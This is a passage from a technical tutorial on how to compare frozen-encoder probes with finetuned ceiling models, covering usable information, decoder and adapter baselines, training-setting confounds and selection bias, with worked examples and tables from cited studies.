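The from-scratch network needs its own training settings. Wu and colleagues' short training with a low learning rate suits a network that is already close to a good solution. A network with random weights would probably end up undertrained, which would make the benefit of pretraining look larger than it is. Their published comparison does not include a RoBERTa trained from scratch.

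Belinkov describes an experiment by Tamkin and colleagues, who reset the weights of only specific layers when finetuning a model on the probing task. The features with high probing scores were not always the ones that mattered for finetuning. A probe can therefore score well on a layer whose pretrained weights matter little for learning the property through finetuning.

This control does not replace a stronger decoder. In the two-bit example, a network trained from scratch would score 100 with either encoder's design, since there are only four possible inputs to learn. That result would show that the ceiling does not depend on pretraining, but not whether the frozen vectors contain the answer.

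### The case for the strongest probe

If the aim is to find out what the vectors contain, it seems odd to restrict the probe at all. Pimentel and colleagues' *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues for using the best-performing probe available, however complex. The argument starts from an identity. For a label T and a vector R,

probe's log loss = H(T | R) + excess

where H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the vector is known, and the excess, which is never negative, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. Subtracting the loss from H(T), the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

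H(T) − log loss ≤ I(T; R)

A better probe has less excess loss, so it gives a tighter bound. For part-of-speech tags in English, H(T) is 3.61 bits and the strongest probe on multilingual BERT has a loss of 0.23 bits, so the vectors contain at least about 3.4 bits of information about the tag. On this view, a probe can learn to predict only what the vectors make predictable, so whether it found the property or learned the task is a false choice.

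The same paper then concludes that if no two words in context ever get exactly the same vector, the vector identifies the whole sentence, and an unlimited decoder could reconstruct the sentence and work out the tag from that. The vector would have as much information about the tag as the sentence does, so B would equal A. Since C never exceeds A, the finetuned model could never beat the best decoder of the frozen vectors. A perfect probe would then measure how predictable the tags are from English sentences, and its score would be the same for any encoder that kept sentences distinct.

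Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT's vectors are unique. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a similar property for language models that read from left to right. If such a model starts with random weights and is trained in the ordinary way, the probability that two different prompts produce the same vector at the last word is zero. They found no matches in billions of comparisons on six models, and their algorithm reconstructed the exact text from a layer's vectors. The theorem has exceptions, such as models that round their numbers coarsely, and it does not cover BERT, in which each word's vector also depends on later words.

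A real encoder is therefore unlikely to discard a property as completely as the lossy encoder does, but it may keep the property only as a very small signal. If the lossy encoder output one billionth of the second bit instead of zero, B would jump from 50 to 100. An ordinary probe would still score about 50, because it would need an enormous weight to use such a small number.

Even the best of many trained probes can miss a good deal of information. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate. On Turkish part-of-speech tags, the best probe on BERT had a log loss of 0.36 bits, while the best probe on fastText, a set of static word vectors, had 0.23. If BERT's vectors identify the word, they contain at least as much information as its static vector, so the BERT probe fell at least 0.13 bits short of what was possible. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to limited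 training data and call for a definition of how easy information is to extract, but they don't offer one.

### Information that a limited decoder can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition. They first fix a family of allowed predictors, V, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information that X provides about Y is

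I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest log loss that a predictor in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can achieve with X. If V contains every function, this is ordinary mutual information. For linear regression with normally distributed errors of fixed size, it is R² multiplied by the variance of the target. A linear probe's R² is thus already a measure of usable information.

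In the two-bit example, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty. The intact encoder's vectors provide 0 bits to linear classifiers and 1 bit to classifiers with a suitable hidden layer. The lossy encoder's vectors provide 0 bits to both. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes more generally that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information with a property even when a linear predictor can use little of that information.

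Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality, because computation can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing power can learn as much from the encrypted text as from the original, but for any realistic reader, decrypting it creates usable information. A neural network's layers can likewise create information that a linear probe can use, and so can finetuning. If finetuning made the intact encoder output |a − b|, the linearly usable information would rise from 0 bits to 1, although the encoder already passed on both bits before finetuning.

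The probe's score, P, estimates what a simple decoder can use in the pretrained vectors. The ceiling's score, C, shows what the whole network can do after finetuning on the labels has changed it. The gap between P and C is evidence of how accessible a property is, but it doesn't measure how much information is missing.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use this framework to answer Pimentel and colleagues. An arbitrary number unique to each sentence would have the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors do, yet nobody would find it equally useful. They conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. In their view, a researcher who chooses a linear probe is making a hypothesis about the form in which the network represents the property. The researcher should therefore choose V for reasons independent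 of the scores.

Usable information can shift between layers. Linear probes on RoBERTa find less and less part-of-speech information in the later layers. The later layers' contribution holds up much better under conditional probing, where the probe also sees the encoder's input vectors. The information that fades is mainly what was already available from the word itself. In ELMo, the advantage over the input vectors falls from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second when the two are probed separately and their scores subtracted, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 when the probe sees both.

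### Probing and finetuning as two estimates

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, use ordinary mutual information and treat linear probing and finetuning as two ways of estimating it. For either method, the label's entropy minus the log loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the method with more capacity usually gives the higher, more accurate bound.

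Their "finetuning" freezes the network up to the layer under study and retrains all the layers above it, unlike the finetuning that produces a ceiling model. The retrained layers act as a large decoder of frozen vectors, so the resulting score estimates B rather than C. The two kinds of finetuning are almost the same for the lowest layers, where they retrain nearly the whole network.

Choi and colleagues tested the idea on XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers and 300 million parameters. Using recordings in six languages, they tried to identify which of 76 words or 99 speech sounds a short clip contained. For words, the linear probe's estimate rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. The true information can't rise with depth, so the early rise must mean that the information became easier for a linear probe to read. Retraining the upper layers gave a higher estimate at every layer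 and showed that the later layers retained word information that the linear probe missed. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, tested at five depths, gave estimates between those of the linear probe and retraining.

The retrained estimate dropped steeply near the top of the network. This is weak evidence that information is really lost there, because hardly any layers remain to retrain, so the decoder is little stronger than a linear probe.

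The shape of the linear curve also depended on the task. For speech sounds, the linear estimate did not fall in the later layers. Choi and colleagues suspected that the word task was harder, so they made it easier by removing the rarer words. The peak in the middle layers became less pronounced, while the retrained estimate, as a share of the label's entropy, stayed about the same. Changing the labels can therefore change the gap between a linear probe and a stronger model, even when the encoder stays the same.

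Even the ranking of the two methods depended on the metric. In the earlier layers of the word task, the retrained network had slightly lower accuracy than the linear probe, but its log loss, which also takes confidence into account, implied more information.

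## Separating the causes of the gap

Finetuning changes the ceiling model's encoder, but this is rarely the only difference between the ceiling and the probe. The ceiling often has a more powerful classifier, and the training settings may suit one model better than the other. All three differences may have affected Wu and colleagues' comparison, so their scores can't show how much of the gap comes from updating the encoder. To find out, a researcher has to train models that lie between the probe and the ceiling.

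### From linear probe to full finetuning

These models form a ladder, in which each one adds a single change to the model before it.

| Model | What changes | What a higher score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned linear probe | Better training settings than an untuned linear probe | Poor settings were holding the probe back |
| Nonlinear probe | One or more hidden layers | The vectors contain the property in a form that a linear probe can't fully use |
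| Probe with learned pooling | Learned weights for combining vectors from different positions | A fixed rule for combining positions was diluting the property |
| Low-rank or partial finetuning | Limited updates to the encoder | A small change to the encoder makes the property easier to predict |
| Full finetuning | Updates to all of the encoder's weights | The task benefits from larger changes |

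Tuning a probe means trying several settings and keeping the one that does best on validation data. This takes little compute because many probes can share one frozen encoder. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) combines five ways of pooling vectors with four learning rates to detect 18 abnormalities in CT scans. The researchers trained all the probes together and evaluated only the best one on the test data. They call this linear probing, although three of the five pooling methods use attention.

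Pooling is necessary when a whole image or sentence has one label but the encoder produces a vector for each position. Average pooling gives every position the same weight. If an encoder divides an image into 196 patches and a bird fills four of them, those four patches make up only 2 percent of the average. Attention pooling learns which positions to emphasise:

aᵢ = exp(q·Khᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·Khⱼ)

pooled vector = Σᵢ aᵢVhᵢ

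Here hᵢ is the frozen vector at position i, aᵢ is its weight, and the probe learns the vector q and the tables K and V. Average pooling is the special case in which all the weights are equal (*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, 2025).

The same paper compares attention-based probes with three kinds of limited finetuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps an original weight matrix, W, fixed and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, so that the encoder uses W + BA. If W is 768 by 768 and the rank is 8, training adjusts 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. BitFit updates only the constants that layers add to their outputs, and LayerNorm tuning updates only the weights that rescale vectors inside the network. Another option is to retrain only the top layers, as Choi and colleagues did with their speech model.

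A high score from limited finetuning does not prove that the frozen vectors already contained the property. In the earlier two-bit example, the lossy encoder discards the second bit because one weight is zero, and changing that weight alone would recover it.

### Why the order matters

*Now We Know?* (Schindlegger, Bounegta and colleagues, 2026) compares two pretrained models for satellite images, TerraMind and THOR. It tests frozen and finetuned encoders with different decoders, which turn the encoder's vectors into a label for every pixel. The linear decoder reads only the encoder's last layer, while a larger decoder, UperNet, reads four layers and combines them at several spatial scales.

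One task was to divide radar images into open water, intermediate ice and packed ice. The metric was mean intersection over union. For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels the model correctly assigned to that class, divided by the number of pixels with that class in either the prediction or the true map. The metric is the average of this ratio over the classes.

With the linear decoder, TerraMind scored 0.627 finetuned and 0.092 frozen, a relative drop of 85 percent. With UperNet, it scored 0.558 finetuned and 0.423 frozen, a drop of 24 percent. The encoder and task are the same, so the choice of decoder determines whether the pretrained vectors look almost useless or fairly good.

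Now suppose that a researcher had trained only the frozen model with the linear decoder and the finetuned model with UperNet. The total gap would be 0.466, and there are two ways to divide it:

- Changing the decoder first adds 0.331, and updating the encoder then adds 0.135.
- Updating the encoder first adds 0.535, and changing the decoder then subtracts 0.069.

Encoder updates therefore account for either 29 or 115 percent of the gap. The table shows the same calculation for three other tasks, using a smaller TerraMind model that the researchers had partly retrained for finer image patches.

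| | Sea ice | Floods | Burn scars | Cocoa farms and mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, linear | 0.092 | 0.825 | 0.680 | 0.639 |
| Frozen, UperNet | 0.423 | 0.915 | 0.845 | 0.805 |
| Finetuned, linear | 0.627 | 0.881 | 0.894 | 0.808 |
| Finetuned, UperNet | 0.558 | 0.919 | 0.892 | 0.830 |
| Encoder's share, decoder changed first | 29% | 4% | 22% | 13% |
| Encoder's share, encoder updated first | 115% | 60% | 101% | 88% |

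The order would not matter if updating the encoder raised the score equally with both decoders. In these tasks the two changes partly substitute for each other, so whichever comes first gets most of the credit. The size of this interaction on sea ice is

0.558 − 0.627 − 0.423 + 0.092 = −0.400

A common compromise is to average each change's contribution over all orders, which gives its Shapley value. On sea ice, this assigns 0.335 to the encoder and 0.131 to the decoder. With three changes, there are six orders and the calculation needs eight models. But averaging can hide the interaction between changes, which is often more informative.

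To measure what the pretrained vectors offer, it makes sense to improve the classifier before updating the encoder. Encoder updates are then credited only with gains that a stronger probe on the frozen encoder couldn't achieve. The ladder above follows this order, but the share of the gap attributed to each cause still depends on the order.

The sea-ice scores are unreliable. Each comes from a single seed, and Schindlegger and colleagues found that validation and test scores diverged on this dataset. They describe the score of 0.092 as near-random. A model that gave every pixel the same label would score about that much if the label were right for 28 percent of pixels, so the frozen linear decoder may have failed to train. The paper also describes the 0.558 inconsistently, as a finetuned score in the main text and a frozen one in an appendix. The other three tasks also have only one seed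 but none of the other problems, and their gap between frozen and finetuned models also shrinks sharply with UperNet. On burn scars, for example, it falls from 0.214 to 0.047.

These results don't show whether UperNet does better on frozen encoders because it is more powerful or because it uses more layers. It takes input from three layers that the linear decoder doesn't use, and one of them may suit the task better than the last layer. Testing a linear decoder on the same four layers would separate these explanations.

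### Captioners and CLIP

The way a probe pools vectors can also favour one encoder over another. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of pretraining an image encoder on captioned web images. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder to produce matching vectors for an image and its caption. A captioner trains the image encoder together with a text decoder that predicts the caption. The researchers retrained CLIP so that both methods used the same data and about the same amount of compute.

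The captioners scored somewhat lower than CLIP with linear probes on ImageNet, a standard image classification dataset. The difference almost vanished when the probes learned to pool with attention. In a separate test with a small transformer decoder on the frozen encoders, the better captioner scored 81.3 on ImageNet and CLIP scored 81.4. With full finetuning, the captioner scored 84.4 and CLIP scored 84.9.

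Tschannen and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the linear result. CLIP averages its image vectors and passes the average through a linear layer, much as a linear probe does, so its training may encourage classes to be linearly separable after averaging. The captioner's text decoder reads the image vectors through attention, so the captioner's training encourages this separability less.

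The gap here is between two encoders, but it would also appear if each encoder's probe score were compared with its finetuned score. The finetuned scores are only half a point apart, so with linear probes the captioner would have a larger relative drop from its finetuned score than CLIP would. With attention pooling, the two drops would be nearly equal.

### Did the probe and the ceiling have the same input?

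A gap can also come from a difference in what the models receive. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes*, Liang, Fan and colleagues (2026) predicted whether each kidney in a CT scan was abnormal, using SuPreM, an encoder that had learned to outline organs in abdominal scans. The best linear probe across five depths of the frozen encoder reached an AUROC of 0.605, while the finetuned model reached 0.840. They concluded that much of the encoder's useful signal becomes available only through finetuning.

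The finetuned model also received a mask in which another network had marked kidney tissue, cysts and tumours. Marking the cysts and tumours nearly gives away the answer, and the description of the probes does not mention a mask. The same paper reports finetuned scores for other inputs, in a table that averages the scores over the left and right kidneys.

| Input to the finetuned model | Finetuned AUROC | Gap from the probe's 0.605 | Relative drop |
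|---|---|---|---|
| Scan cropped to the kidneys, with full mask | 0.840 | 0.235 | 28% |
| Cropped scan without a mask | 0.712 | 0.107 | 15% |
| Whole scan without a mask | 0.630 | 0.025 | 4% |

If the probes were given only the whole scan, nearly all of the published gap comes from the cropping and the mask. If they were given the mask too, the full gap of 0.235 remains, but finetuning may have taught the encoder to use the mask as well as to recognise abnormal kidneys, since SuPreM's pretraining presumably used scans without masks.

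### What finetuning does to the vectors

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) uses the same type of classifier throughout and changes only the encoder. Zhou and Srikumar finetuned five sizes of BERT on five tasks, froze the finetuned encoders, and trained new probes on the original and finetuned versions. They used probes with two hidden layers and tuned the layer sizes and regularisation for both versions. The difference between the two probe scores therefore isolates the effect of updating the encoder, at least for this kind of probe.

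They also studied how the vectors are arranged. They sorted the labelled examples into clusters so that each cluster has a single label and the regions the clusters span do not overlap. A linear classifier can separate the examples if there is one cluster per label, but not if there are more. The table gives the results for the smallest BERT, which has 4.4 million parameters.

| Task | Clusters before finetuning | Clusters after | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after |
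|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3,936 | 20 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| Grammatical relation between two given words | 653 | 46 | 86.7 | 89.0 |
| Function of a preposition | 402 | 40 | 74.1 | 74.4 |
| Semantic role of a preposition | 46 | 46 | 58.4 | 60.3 |
| Type of question | 399 | 51 | 68.1 | 84.0 |

For part of speech, finetuning made the arrangement almost 200 times simpler by this measure, but the nonlinear probe gained less than one point. It could evidently already separate the labels in the original arrangement. A linear probe would probably have gained more, but Zhou and Srikumar did not train one.

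Question type is the exception, with a gain of 16 points. For this task the probe reads only the vector at the special token BERT adds to the start of each sentence. Finetuning can train the encoder to gather the relevant information in that vector. A probe that learned to pool all positions might recover some of those 16 points from the frozen encoder, but Zhou and Srikumar didn't test this.

Before finetuning, a linear classifier could separate the labels in the 110-million-parameter BERT for every task except question type, but finetuning still pushed the clusters further apart. Finetuning on preposition function moved all 40 of its labels away from their nearest neighbours and raised probe accuracy from 87.8 to 89.6. Finetuning on part of speech moved the same 40 labels closer to their neighbours, because all prepositions share one part-of-speech tag, and probe accuracy for preposition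 function fell to 83.2. A ceiling model's vectors can therefore be worse than the original ones for predicting other properties.

Finetuning preserved some of the encoder's original structure, however. It changed the upper layers more than the lower ones, as earlier studies also found. Even in the upper layers, the distances between label clusters before and after finetuning had a correlation above 0.5, so labels that started close together tended to stay relatively close.

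In one case, finetuning a 29-million-parameter BERT lowered the probe's accuracy on preposition function from 86.3 to 85.1. The clusters in the training and test data also became less alike, with the correlation between their layouts dropping from 0.82 to 0.44. Zhou and Srikumar suspect that this divergence hurt generalisation, but they saw only one such case and leave the question open.

### The gap between syntax and semantics again

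Wu and colleagues trained two of the four models needed to separate the effect of the classifier from the effect of updating the encoder. They did not train a frozen encoder with a classifier that has hidden layers, or a finetuned encoder with a classifier that has none. The explanations below are therefore inferences from their set-up, not results.

The hidden layers matter only because they are nonlinear. Suppose that they merely multiplied the encoder's vectors for the head and the dependent, h and d, by tables A and B. The main term of the arc score would be

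(Ah)ᵀU(Bd) = hᵀ(AᵀUB)d

which has the same form as the probe's own score, with AᵀUB in place of U. The probe can therefore already treat a word differently as a head and as a dependent. It can't transform the vectors nonlinearly before comparing them, and Zhou and Srikumar's part-of-speech result suggests that this may be a real handicap on frozen vectors.

The training settings may also have favoured the ceiling. The learning rate of 0.00002 suits finetuning, but the probe learns its weights from scratch. AdamW usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. Ten passes over the syntactic data in batches of eight make about 49,800 updates, so a weight could move by roughly 1 if every update pushed it the same way, and normally by much less. Schindlegger and colleagues also finetuned at 0.00002, but they used five times that rate for frozen encoders to help the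 decoder converge, and they allowed up to 200 passes over the data. Wu and colleagues' probes may also have needed a higher learning rate and more passes.

Undertraining could also explain why RoBERTa-large's probes scored lower than the base model's. The large model's vectors have 1,024 numbers instead of 768, so the probe's table for scoring arcs has about 1.05 million weights instead of 590,000, but both probes had the same number of updates at the same learning rate. In the ceiling models, the hidden layers reduce the vectors to 512 numbers for both model sizes, so the corresponding table doesn't grow. Alternatively, the large model's final vectors, which come after 24 layers instead of 12, may be more specialised for predicting masked words and harder for a linear probe to use.

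THOR shows a similar reversal on sea ice. With the finest image patches, the smaller version outscored the larger by 0.825 to 0.642 when frozen, but after finetuning the larger version led by 0.873 to 0.660. The higher learning rate used for frozen encoders did not prevent this, so undertraining may not be the whole explanation for RoBERTa either. Schindlegger and colleagues suggest that larger encoders may not transfer better to kinds of data that were scarce in pretraining, but they consider the dataset's instability an equally plausible cause.

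The conclusion that syntax is easier to extract than semantics is less affected by these problems, because both tasks used the same pair of designs. To create the 10-point difference between the two gaps, the lack of hidden layers or poor training would have to hurt the semantic probe more than the syntactic one. This is possible because the semantic probe had about 15 percent fewer updates and may depend more on nonlinear processing, but the published scores provide no evidence of it.

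Retraining the probes at several learning rates, with and without hidden layers, would test most of these explanations without more finetuning. If RoBERTa-large's linear probe outscored the base model's at a higher learning rate, the original decline would be due to how the probe was trained. If RoBERTa-large caught up only when the probes had hidden layers, it would probably encode the structure less linearly than the base model.

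## When the finetuned model is too weak to be a ceiling

A finetuned model can score well below what its task allows, which makes a probe look better than it should. Suppose a probe scores 75 and a well-trained ceiling model would score 90, but poor training leaves the ceiling model at 80. The table uses the guessing score of 50 as the floor.

| | Ceiling of 90 | Ceiling of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | −15 | −5 |
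| Relative drop | 16.7% | 6.3% |
| Share of headroom recovered | 62.5% | 83.3% |
| Share of the probe's errors removed by finetuning | 60% | 20% |

The probe and the encoder are the same in both columns.

Wu and colleagues' comparison of syntax and semantics holds even if the finetuned model is too weak to be a ceiling. If the syntactic ceiling were a perfect 100 instead of 95.2, RoBERTa-base's relative drop on syntax would be 18.3 percent, still less than the 24.9 percent on semantics. A higher semantic ceiling would widen the difference.

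Finetuning with too high a learning rate can wreck useful features early in training, and too low a rate can leave the model undertrained. With few labels, a model with hundreds of millions of adjustable weights can fit the training examples without learning anything that generalises. Some runs collapse, and the model gives every input the same label. Training length also matters. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv2 for Large-Scale Font Classification* (2026), a fully finetuned image encoder scored 93.4 percent after 50 passes over the data but 95.9 percent after about 80. The paper attributes the lower score to overfitting, but stopping too early better explains the 2.5-point gap.

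### How a new classifier can distort good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes how finetuning can damage a good encoder. The new classifier on top usually starts with random or zero weights. Training adjusts the classifier and the encoder together, so the encoder changes to suit a classifier that is still wrong.

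A model with three weights can show the effect. Each input is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 3x₁ + 4x₂. The pretrained encoder computes a single feature, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and the top layer multiplies it by a weight v. Setting v = 5 gives the correct output for every input. But x₂ is zero in all the training examples.

1. A linear probe leaves the feature alone and learns v = 5, since 5 × 0.6 = 3. It is then correct for all inputs, including those where x₂ is not zero.
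2. Finetuning starts from v = 0. To reduce the error, it raises both v and the encoder's weight on x₁.
3. The encoder's weight on x₂ stays at 0.8, because x₂ never affects the training error.
4. Training ends when v times the weight on x₁ equals 3. With very small steps, v is then about 1.68 and the weight on x₁ about 1.78.
5. The finetuned model computes 3x₁ + 1.34x₂. It is correct on inputs like the training data, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it predicts 1.34 instead of 4.

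Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks with two layers. If the pretrained features are good enough, the finetuned model's error outside the training data stays above a fixed bound throughout training, so early stopping can't remove it. They propose training a linear probe first and starting finetuning from its weights. In the example, finetuning would start from v = 5, where the training error is already zero, so it would change nothing.

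The experiments tested this on image classifiers with ten kinds of distribution shift, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs, clip art and paintings. For most datasets, the finetuning learning rate was the one of six that did best on validation data.

| Average accuracy | Test data like the training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full finetuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
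| Linear probe, then finetuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The linear probe beat full finetuning on 8 of the 10 shifted datasets. The two exceptions were designed to closely resemble the original test data. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point using the shifted data itself, finetuning averaged 61.3 and the probe averaged 67.1.

Most probing studies test on data like the training data, where a finetuned model usually scores higher than a probe. On the sketches, the probe scored 89.4 and the finetuned model only 84.5, even though the test data had not shifted from the training data. Starting finetuning from the probe's weights raised the finetuned score to 91.6. The probe is therefore 5.8 percent above the ceiling set by the first finetuned model and 2.4 percent below the ceiling set by the second. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set, about 20,000 images,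 may have been too small. With few examples, even an ordinary test set can vary in ways that the training data didn't cover, as x₂ does in the example.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) complicates this account. It finetuned a small network that already had 20 of the 21 features it needed. Training a linear probe first only delayed the distortion, which ended up about as large as with ordinary finetuning. The probe's weights had compensated for the missing feature, so they had to change again as the network learned it. Training the inner layer much more slowly than the outer one, or penalising changes to the inner weights, preserved the old features and improved generalisation.

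The loss under distribution shift doesn't always occur, either. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that accuracy on shifted data closely followed ordinary accuracy during finetuning. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) trained sentiment classifiers on six datasets and tested them on reviews from other sources. Finetuned RoBERTa-large averaged 91.1 percent, and an elaborate classifier on the frozen encoder averaged 90.2 percent. These results don't contradict Kumar and colleagues' theory, which requires good pretrained features and a large shift, but they show that it doesn't always apply.

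### Small adapters that beat full finetuning

An adapter is a small trainable module inserted into an otherwise frozen encoder. *AdapterTune* (Khazem, 2026) adds one after each layer of an image encoder. The adapter compresses the layer's vector to 16 numbers, expands it again and adds the result to the original vector. This result is zero when training begins, so the adapted encoder is initially identical to the pretrained one.

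The adapters trained about 1 percent as many weights as full finetuning but outscored it in 10 of 15 combinations of dataset and encoder. The largest difference was on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, where the largest encoder scored 91.21 percent with adapters and 80.65 percent with full finetuning. A linear probe on the frozen encoder scored 81.5 percent, which is 1 percent above the usual ceiling of full finetuning but 10.6 percent below the adapted model. Across the full benchmark of nine datasets and three encoders, the linear probe beat full finetuning in 9 of 27 combinations.

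Khazem trained every method with the AdamW optimiser, a peak learning rate of 0.001 and 50 passes over the data, to separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of hyperparameter tuning. Khazem concludes that adapters do better because they overfit less. Training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 11 to 13 points with full finetuning but by only 1.7 to 2.7 points with adapters.

Khazem's recipe probably put full finetuning at a disadvantage. Its learning rate is 50 times the one Wu and colleagues used. Uddin and colleagues tried two rates for each method. Full finetuning usually did better with 0.00001, while the two options for LoRA were 0.0003 and 0.001. They tested text encoders, so the best rates may differ for images, but Khazem's own scores also suggest a problem. On CIFAR-10, pet breeds and food photographs, the largest encoder scored lower after full finetuning than the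 smallest, which has about one-seventeenth as many weights. When frozen, the largest encoder scored higher on all three. Khazem varied the learning rate for the adapters, whose scores hardly changed, but not for full finetuning.

A shared learning rate can distort comparisons in other settings too. *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control* (2026) found that in distillation, where one model learns from another, changing the shared rate within a tenfold range changed one method's measured advantage over another by an order of magnitude.

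Tuning the learning rate separately for each method sometimes removes the difference between full finetuning and LoRA. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for detecting unsafe prompts. Full finetuning led by 2 to 3 points at conventional learning rates, but on the encoder the two were equivalent once the researchers chose both rates by the same search.

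Full finetuning may be too weak a ceiling even when its learning rate is tuned. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) adapted 18 language models to 17 tasks and chose full finetuning's learning rate from six values for each model and task. Full finetuning averaged 71.8 percent and LoRA 74.5. An even simpler adapter, which adds one learned vector per layer, the same for every input, averaged 74.6. The unadapted models averaged 62.0. In such cases an adapter would set a better ceiling.

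### Finetuning with few labels

Uddin and colleagues measured how probes and finetuned models improve with more labels, using RoBERTa-large on 11 text classification datasets, mostly about sentiment. One of their linear probes puts the text in a template such as "It was ___" and classifies the encoder's vector at the blank. Their prompt-based finetuning uses the same template, but updates the whole encoder and picks a class by how well words such as "great" or "terrible" fit the blank. It reuses the encoder's pretrained word-prediction layer, whereas ordinary finetuning uses the text without a template and adds a new, randomly initialized classifier.

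| Training labels | Prompted probe | Ordinary finetuning | Prompt-based finetuning | Relative drop from ordinary | Relative drop from prompt-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 86.5 | 87.8 | 91.9 | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| 128 | 88.1 | 90.7 | 92.8 | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| 512 | 90.1 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| 8,192, or all available | 92.5 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 2.2% | 2.7% |

The probe seems to fall further behind ordinary finetuning as the number of labels increases from 64 to 512, but its relative drop from prompt-based finetuning shrinks at every step. The prompt-based ceiling is the better match for this probe because both use the same template. Its lead over ordinary finetuning at 64 labels fits Kumar and colleagues' explanation, but the template may also help.

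With 64 labels, the prompted probe beat ordinary finetuning on 5 of the 11 datasets. With 128 labels it won on one, and with 512 on none. On six further datasets, most with more classes, it won on two with 512 labels but on none with 8,192. So a label count that is enough for one task can be too low for another.

Ordinary finetuning was also unstable with 64 labels. On a dataset of question types, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points over three runs, even though every run had 1,024 extra labelled examples for choosing the learning rate and stopping point. When Uddin and colleagues provided only 16 examples per class for training and 16 for these choices, ordinary finetuning averaged 84.7 percent and prompt-based finetuning 90.5. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can identify acceptable English sentences, ordinary finetuning scored 69.9, while calling every sentence acceptable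 would have scored 69.1. A recovered share would be meaningless with a gap of only 0.8 points.

The study's main method is a more elaborate classifier that combines vectors from several templates and layers of the frozen encoder. On the 11 datasets, it beat ordinary finetuning at every label count, by 3.5 points with 64 labels and 0.3 points with 8,192, so the finetuned scores were not a ceiling for the frozen vectors. But the researchers developed this classifier over eight versions, guided partly by test results on the same datasets, and gave finetuning one fixed procedure. That procedure selected the lower of its two learning rates in 76 of 96 cases, so an even lower one might have worked better. On the six further datasets, the frozen classifier was ahead by 0.5 points with 512 labels and behind by 0.4 with 8,192, and neither difference is statistically reliable.

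Reducing the labels can hurt probing more than finetuning. In *Infra-Bench CLS*, cutting the training data to 30 percent lowered the scores of linear probes by a larger fraction than those of finetuned satellite-image models.

### Getting a better ceiling

An equal tuning budget means the same number of trials for each method, not the same settings. The researcher should search a range of learning rates suited to each method and extend the range if the best value is at its edge. Tuning also shows how much a ranking depends on the settings. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that variants of LoRA reached nearly the same peak score once each had a suitable learning rate, although one variant needed a rate less than a tenth of standard LoRA's.

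Several seeds are necessary because a single run can be badly misleading. Alderete and colleagues cite results in which changing only the seed gave BERT-Large's scores on small tasks a standard deviation of 6 to 10 points. They also cite a simulation in which comparisons with one run per method missed about three in four real improvements. Researchers should also state how they handled collapsed runs. Uddin and colleagues report how many runs collapsed and exclude them from the averages, which makes sense if the ceiling represents successful finetuning. In their main experiments, 4 of 264 ordinary finetuning runs and 20 of 264 LoRA runs collapsed.

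The best of several adaptation methods is usually a stronger ceiling than full finetuning alone. Each method's expected score is a lower bound on the attainable score, so the highest is the tightest bound. Reasonable candidates are full finetuning, finetuning that starts from a trained probe, LoRA and, for text, prompt-based finetuning. No method is best on every task, and although prompt-based finetuning had the best average with 16 labels per class, it scored only 57.8 on CoLA. There is probably little need to try many kinds of adapter, since *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that they reach similar accuracy on image tasks when carefully tuned. The report should name the winning method, because the gap between the probe and the ceiling no longer describes full finetuning.

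Taking the maximum introduces selection bias. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 90 percent and the test set has 500 examples. Each measured score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the five scores would be about 1.6 points too high on average. Errors on a shared test set are correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the bias to about 1.1 points. Either way, the ceiling would be too high and the probe would look too weak. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the method on validation data and report its test score. The probe also needs a comparable number of attempts, or the gap will partly reflect unequal effort.

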